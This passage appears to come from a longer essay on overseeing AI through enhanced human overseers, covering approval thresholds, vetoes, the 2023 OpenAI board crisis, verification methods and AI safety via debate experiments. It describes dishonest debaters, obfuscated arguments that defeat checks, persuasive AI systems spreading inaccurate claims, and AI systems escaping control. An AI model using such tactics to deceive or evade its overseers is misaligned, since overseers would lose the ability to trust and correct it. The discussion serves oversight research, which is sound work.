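| 10% | 5% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 69% | 6% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 66% | 90% |

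Requiring all five holders to agree helps a great deal if they decide separately, but makes no difference if they all hear the same argument and react the same way. The project can make separate decisions more likely by keeping the holders apart and letting each consult her own advisers. Telling them to check only a list of facts also helps, as long as they refuse to make exceptions.

Holders who collude knowingly break the rule because they gain from it. A k-of-n rule offers no protection when k holders want the same forbidden thing. Five enhanced overseers might disagree about every AI system and still all want longer terms, larger budgets and fewer audits.

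### How many approvals to require

A project that makes forbidden actions harder also makes useful ones harder. Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 holders can block any action by refusing, so blocking takes three holders under a 3-of-5 rule and one under a 5-of-5 rule. Li and Hai (2026) study this trade-off when members' errors are correlated, in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The table shows the trade-off for the five overseers from the earlier example, who each judge both good and bad proposals correctly 80% of the time.

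| Approvals needed | Good proposals passed, independent errors | Bad proposals passed, independent errors | Good proposals passed, shared error | Bad proposals passed, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% | 89% | 11% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 81% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 50% | 10% |

If committee members' errors are independent, a unanimity rule stops nearly every bad proposal but also blocks two-thirds of the good ones. If their errors are shared, the rule blocks half of the good ones and lets through a tenth of the bad ones, about 300 times as many as with independent errors.

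This matters most when a wrong approval is disastrous. Suppose again that a wrong approval does a thousand times as much harm as a right one does good, so that a board without the overseers' votes must be 99.9% confident that a proposal is good. If five overseers err independently and must all agree, relying on them does more good than harm on average, even when half of the proposals are bad. If the overseers sometimes err together, the board must be more than 99% confident before the vote, whichever of the three thresholds it uses. A committee whose members sometimes err together is therefore a poor basis for approving a superintelligence, though it may be good enough for decisions that people can reverse.

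Li and Hai tested their approach on 174,384 votes by 28 language models to accept or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Setting the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for shared error raised the reduction to about 16%. They also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when members err together more often on bad cases than on good ones. Enhanced overseers could easily err this way, since a flawed safety proof that convinces one of them would probably convince the others.

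### Committees of enhanced and ordinary members

A project could add people of ordinary ability to the committee so that its members make different mistakes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent members can make a majority less reliable. Suppose one enhanced overseer is right 95% of the time and four ordinary members are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If all five votes count equally, the majority is right about 80% of the time, much less often than the overseer alone.

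If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the best weight for each member's vote is the logarithm of her odds of being right. This gives the overseer 2.9 and each ordinary member 0.4, so she outvotes all four even when they agree, and their votes add no accuracy. But their votes are useful if the overseer may be dishonest. If she deliberately votes for the wrong answer, equal voting still gets it right 48% of the time, while following her never does. With these numbers, and if all mistakes are equally bad, equal voting is better only if the chance that she is dishonest is above about 24%.

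Experiments suggest that people do not, without help, give each other's judgments the right weight. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a study by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) in which pairs of people judged the contrast of briefly shown images. Each person first decided alone, and pairs who disagreed then discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member when the two had similar ability, but not when their abilities were very different.

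Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which people share how confident they are but not how reliable their confidence is. In the model, two people with sensitivities a and b have a joint sensitivity of (a + b)/√2, where higher sensitivity means being able to detect smaller differences in contrast. When the weaker member has 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair does 13% better than the stronger member alone. At 20%, the pair does 15% worse. The break-even point is about 41%.

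People also tend to treat their colleagues as equals. *Making better decisions in groups* calls this equality bias and suggests that it may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) studied pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. The less accurate partners gave their own opinions too much weight, and the more accurate ones gave theirs too little. They did so even when the researchers told both partners how well each was doing.

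These pairs were ordinary people doing a simple task, and neither partner had a reputation as a genius. On a committee with a famous enhanced overseer, I-am-no-expert deference seems more likely, with ordinary members copying her vote instead of using their own judgement. The committee would then be as accurate as she is, but it would give no protection if she became corrupt. Training members to avoid this deference, which wastes their ability, will push them towards equality bias, which wastes hers, and training them to avoid equality bias will push them towards deference. Members could record their votes before she speaks, which would at least show how often they change their minds afterwards.

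### Members who may block but not propose

In a better arrangement, only enhanced overseers may propose actions, and ordinary members may only block them. This prevents ordinary members from launching harmful projects out of ignorance, while still letting them stop a corrupt overseer.

Ordinary members who hold a veto will sometimes block good proposals. Suppose one proposal in 100 is bad, and these members block 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. For every 100 proposals, they block about 20 good ones and an average of 0.6 bad ones. The veto is worth having if a bad proposal does more than 33 times as much harm as a good one does good. But if members cannot tell good proposals from bad, their veto does no better than approving everything or approving nothing, whichever is better. They therefore have to base it on facts they can recognise, such as an unfinished audit or an overseer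 who refuses to answer questions.

Blocking is also dangerous when the proposal would prevent harm. An overseer might want to shut down an AI system that she believes is about to escape, and an ordinary member who sees nothing wrong with it could stop her. The rules should therefore make it easier to stop a system than to start one. Starting a powerful system might need five approvals, while any one member, enhanced or not, could pause it. A pause can still do harm if the system is running a hospital or defending a power grid, and the rule would also let a corrupt overseer halt the work of an honest one.

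A veto also doesn't help when a system already in use becomes dangerous and no overseer proposes to withdraw it, because there is no proposal to block. Ordinary members should therefore be able to initiate a few protective steps themselves, such as a pause, an outside audit or a medical examination of an overseer.

A mistaken veto does less harm if it expires. The British House of Lords can delay most bills from the House of Commons by about a year but cannot stop them permanently. An ordinary member's veto might likewise lapse after six months. A mistaken veto would delay an honest overseer by no more than that, but a dishonest overseer could wait for the veto to lapse, unless the members used the time to find evidence against her.

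### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Separate offices protect a project only if each can use its powers when another resists. On paper, OpenAI had such a division, with a nonprofit board that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

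The board could dismiss Altman, but the company depended on Microsoft and its employees, whom the board did not control. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computers. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the dismissal had put at risk. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

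The directors' complaint was about honesty, which they could judge without following the company's research, so a gap in understanding was not the main problem. But they gave the public few details, so employees and investors had little reason to side with them. The directors may also have been wrong. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

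Whoever was right, the directors had formal authority to dismiss him but almost no power to make the dismissal last. An enhancement project would face the same danger if its engineers were loyal to the overseer, or if the company supplying its computers wanted her back. The body that can dismiss her should also control her access to the laboratory and its budget, and have a successor ready. It should be able to point to a breach that outsiders can verify, such as a missed audit, because staff who admire the overseer will not take the board's word over hers.

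### Different methods and rival appointers

The obvious remedy for shared error is to enhance overseers in different ways. If one has an implant and another takes a drug, a side effect of the implant will not affect both. This should help most against changes in values caused by a particular method, and less against false beliefs they both acquired from the same teachers.

AI models with different designs still seem to make many of the same mistakes. Kohli found that models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent voters. Goel and colleagues report that even a different network architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes differ. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than other models did. If people are similar in this respect, a project would gain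 more by giving overseers different training and evidence than by giving them different implants. There may also be only one enhancement method that works, in which case the project could not vary the implants.

Having rival bodies appoint the overseers mainly guards against collusion. In many countries, opposing parties send observers to the same vote count so that each can object if the other cheats. Similarly, three governments that distrust each other could each appoint some of the overseers and hold some of the shares. An overseer who wanted to start a forbidden training run would then need help from the appointees of rival governments, which would want to expose her. The appointees might still collude over things they all want, such as longer terms. Rivals also block each other for reasons unrelated to the proposal, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council have often done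 with their vetoes.

A project can make collusion harder still by choosing reviewers at random. Suppose an overseer has four allies among her 19 colleagues and needs the approval of all three members of a randomly chosen panel. The chance that all three are allies is about 0.4%. If two approvals are enough, the chance of drawing at least two allies is about 10%. But if she can withdraw her proposal and resubmit it to a new panel 50 times, her chance of drawing three allies at least once rises to about 19%, so a refusal has to count against later attempts.

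Rival overseers also have a reason to look for each other's mistakes and report them to the board. The board then has to decide which overseer is right, even though both are far more capable than its members.

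## Testing answers and arguments that the judge could not have produced

When two enhanced overseers disagree, the board only has to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which can be much easier than finding the answer. Someone who could never complete a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Some mathematical claims are so much easier to check than to work out that the judge hardly needs to understand the subject.

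### Checking a product without working it out

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices means combining every row of the first with every column of the second, and for two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an overseer gives the board a grid C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a claim without repeating the work:

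1. Toss a coin for each column of C, and write down the results as a list *r* of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. If the answers from steps 2 and 3 differ, C is wrong. If they agree, toss the coins again and repeat.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the overseer submits C, in which the last number is 51. If the coins give *r* = (0, 1), then B times *r* is (6, 8), and A times (6, 8) is (1 × 6 + 2 × 8, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8), or (22, 50). C times *r* is (22, 51). The two results differ, so the board has caught the error. The table shows all four possible tosses.

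| *r* | A times (B times *r*) | C times *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Catches the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Catches the error |

A round misses this error half the time, and it misses any other wrong product at most half the time. If a number in C is wrong, the coin for its column determines whether that error enters the result. With the other coins fixed, changing this one from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so they can agree for at most one of its two values. Twenty rounds therefore miss a wrong product less than once in a million. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, they take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

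The overseer's intelligence does not affect these odds, as long as the board tosses the coins after she hands over C and she cannot predict the results. If she knew that *r* would be (1, 0), she could put any errors in the second column without being caught.

### Asking questions back

In the 1980s computer scientists extended this idea to interactive proofs, in which the judge questions the person making the claim. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess. If she is right 20 times in a row, he can be almost certain that they differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

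A board could test an overseer who claims to see a difference between the internal workings of two AI systems that nobody else can see. It would show her unlabelled recordings of both systems in random order, after removing clues such as file size, and ask which system each came from. If she is always right, the difference she sees is real, but the test wouldn't show that it has anything to do with safety.

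Around 1990, Adi Shamir and others proved that a judge with an ordinary computer and a coin to toss can use this kind of questioning to check any claim that some computer could settle with a manageable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. A liar of unlimited intelligence would have almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. But the claim has to be a precise mathematical statement, and few of an overseer's important claims are.

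### Which decisions have this form

Mathematicians can write formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line. If the overseer wrote her 200-page proof this way, the board would no longer need to take her word for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proof would be hard information again. People would still have to decide whether the statement she had proved was the one they cared about. For example, a valid proof that an AI system cannot send data over the laboratory's network would not rule out the system persuading a technician to carry data out on a disk.

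A prediction with a date is also easy to check, since the board only has to wait. But it takes many predictions to test a claim about rare events. Suppose an overseer says that each of 20 new systems has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and none of them does. The chance of seeing no accidents is 82% if she is right, but still 36% if the real risk is 5% for each system, so the record is only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 5%.

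The question of whether an AI design will stay safe once it can escape control does not have this form, although the board can check how the system behaved in a test. If an overseer makes a value judgement, such as that a 1% risk of catastrophe is worth taking for new medicines, no later event will show whether she was right. The board can still check the facts she relies on and whether she applied the same standard last year.

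### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. She knows too little about the subject to judge it herself, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

1. The arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
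3. Assessments by people qualified to judge the two experts, including formal credentials.
4. Interests and biases that might affect what the experts say.
5. The experts' track records.

Goldman accepts that a novice will not understand much of what the experts argue. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores some, which he thinks can be an indirect sign of who knows more. This would be a poor sign with two enhanced overseers, because either could produce a fluent reply to anything, and the board might not be able to tell a good reply from an evasion.

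Agreement from others supports an answer only if they reached it with some independence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, so their agreement adds nothing. Enhanced overseers with the same training might be only a little more independent than those followers. Credentials the overseers earned before enhancement would be out of date, and only other enhanced people could examine them now, so the board would have to trust those examiners first.

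Evidence about overseers' interests remains much more useful when the judge cannot evaluate their arguments. An accountant who doesn't understand an AI system can still discover that the company behind it has promised a job to an overseer who wants to approve it. Such evidence helps the board choose between overseers only if their interests differ, and an overseer with a bad motive may still be right.

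Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. She can check an expert's answer to any question in this way if ordinary people can eventually see the answer. A project should therefore have all its overseers record predictions on the same questions from their first day, so that the board can compare their records when they disagree. Suppose two overseers have given opposite answers to 20 such questions and one was right 15 times. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The better forecaster could still be lying about the question that matters most to her.

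### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to make the experts' arguments useful to a judge who cannot assess them alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it for AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, a person decides which has won, and developers train both systems to win. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth.

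The judge has less to do because the debaters choose what she looks at. If one overseer presents a safety argument with a million small steps and another thinks it contains a mistake, the critic picks the tenth of the argument that he thinks contains the mistake, then a tenth of that, and so on. After six rounds they are arguing about a single step, which may be simple enough for the judge to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only make simple checks can settle the same large class of mathematical questions that interactive proofs can.

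*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) included only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and described debate in ordinary language as a proposal. Its theory also assumed that the honest debater could do an unrealistic amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even if the dishonest one can do exponentially more.

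### Experiments with human judges

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see short quotations from it that software had verified. For comparison, other judges heard from a single expert in a "consultancy", where the expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. The researchers also ran both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the expert.

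In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories with newer AI models as the experts. Human judges without help from an expert answered 60% of the questions correctly.

Later experiments used real-world topics instead of a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often the human judges were right, with their accuracy beforehand in brackets where the researchers measured it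 the same way.

| Experiment | Experts | One expert | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 60% (61%) | 70% (63%) |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 49% (51%) | 58% (41%) |

Debate did better than a single expert except in the test with GPT-4, which repeated quotations and argued badly. Michael and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% but lowered it in consultancies, where a single expert advises the judge. Skilled human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern with AI judges when they selected the experts' most persuasive arguments. This is encouraging for a project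 with enhanced overseers, because it suggests that better debaters can make debate more reliable even though they make one-sided advice less reliable.

But the story experiments mostly tested judges who couldn't see the story. Given the story and enough time, those judges could probably have answered about nine in ten of the questions themselves, whereas an enhanced overseer's board may not understand the issue even after reading every document. Khan and colleagues accept that future AI systems may reason better than their judges as well as have more information. They also say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

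The experiment by Carro and colleagues had no hidden story, and its results are weaker. After a debate, judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The debate and consultancy groups also started at different levels, so they can only be compared roughly. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in a larger pool of judges who had seen a debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

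### AI judges and the gap in reasoning

Researchers can test a real difference in reasoning more easily with AI models, because they can give a weaker model all the information and see whether a stronger one helps it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this with programming problems and visual puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution, another copy of it criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct.

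Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a board of ordinary people could easily make the same mistake with a famous overseer. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so a board might not need long debates.

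Other results with AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, greater general ability helped the judge but not the dishonest debater. Ordinary judges would not get this benefit, because their ability stays fixed.

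Even the best of these accuracies is too low for the largest decisions. A board that needs to be 99.9% confident before approving a powerful AI system cannot rely on one judge who is right 88% of the time. If half of all proposals are bad and several such judges err independently, the board can be 99.7% confident when three judges all say yes, and 99.97% confident when four do. But judges who watch the same debate will probably share some errors. Groups still seem to help somewhat. When Carro and colleagues combined separate human votes, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

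### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate narrows a dispute to one step that the judge can check, so it fails if nobody can find the flawed step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses "obfuscated arguments", in which a debater splits her claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent has a practical way to find it.

For example, suppose an overseer claims that a certain 300-digit number is prime. To support this, she divides all the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Her rival runs the Miller-Rabin test, a quick calculation, which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her thousand statements is false. But the test does not reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably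 choose one where she is right.

The board could run the Miller-Rabin test too, so this trick would not fool it. There may be no similar test for a safety argument. An honest critic might have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. If the board accepts every argument that the critic doubts but cannot refute, a dishonest overseer can win by making hers long and tangled. If it rejects them, it will also reject sound arguments that happen to be long.

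Under the paper's remedy, the critic estimates how likely each statement is to be true instead of naming the false one. If he gives each of the thousand statements a probability of 99.9%, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. To defend her conclusion, the overseer must then show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't do if she can't tell the false statement from the true ones either. An honest overseer might also struggle to show that the estimates are too low if her conclusion needs every one of the thousand steps. This suggests that a board should prefer arguments that would still hold despite a few small mistakes.

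### How easily people are persuaded

The way a debater argues can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon, padding and faulty logic moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

Other experiments have measured how persuasive AI systems are when no opponent rebuts them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations in four experiments. In one, AI systems and elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's opinions on British policy questions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a conversation about another topic,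 the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. In another experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words a reply, against 54 for the debaters, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Whether people thought the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

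This is a strong reason not to let an overseer brief the board alone. The study used policy questions, which have no agreed right answer, so it does not show how often people would accept a wrong answer to a factual question. But it does show that listeners are poor at screening out false statements, and the board would have to do that itself if nobody else in the room could correct the overseer.

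The result with the limited AI is more reassuring. An enhanced overseer who talks at a normal speed may overwhelm the board less than her intelligence suggests, although she could still do so with a long written submission. A strict word limit would have few drawbacks, such as the 100 words a turn that Carro and colleagues allowed debaters. Waiting before a decision might help too. In the follow-up to the opinion experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Nobody knows how much of this drop happened in the first week, and anything the board signed on the day would still stand after the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues also studied typed conversations between strangers, whereas a board would meet the overseer in person and might have admired her for years.

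### From AI debaters to enhanced people

Researchers can use one AI model for both sides of a debate, then swap the sides and run it again with no memory of the first round. They can also train the model on thousands of debates. A project cannot do these things with people, and enhanced debaters would have reputations, friendships and interests that could influence the debate.

Reputation can make debate work better, because a person whom the board catches lying may lose its trust for the rest of her career. Michael and colleagues noticed that judges usually turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, without being told to. But a board may also stop checking the arguments of someone with a great reputation. The project could remove names from the written arguments, but this would hide the track records that Goldman considers so useful. It could instead let the board reach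 a provisional verdict on the anonymous arguments, then reveal who wrote them, and ask for reasons if the verdict changes.

Personal relationships can interfere with debate in a small group. An overseer who expects to share a laboratory with her rival for ten years may not press an objection that would humiliate him. Two overseers who dislike each other may fight over trivial points and leave the board more confused. The project could let critics submit objections anonymously, but so few people would be able to write them that the target would often guess who had.

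The experiments also required many of the experts to defend a wrong answer. Regularly requiring this of enhanced overseers would give them practice at deceiving the board, which seems unwise. Elasky and colleagues' format would suit people better, since the critic says what it actually thinks of the proposed answer.

Shared interests are the hardest problem to deal with. In most of these experiments, one side had to argue for the right answer. Two real overseers might collude, or sincerely make the same mistake, and then both would tell the board that an unsafe system is safe. A project could pay an additional overseer to attack every proposal, as the Catholic Church's devil's advocate once argued against candidates for sainthood. Because she would object to everything, the board would learn nothing from the fact that she objected, and would have to look at whether she had found a step that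 the others could not defend. She would not find that step if she had the same blind spot as the others.
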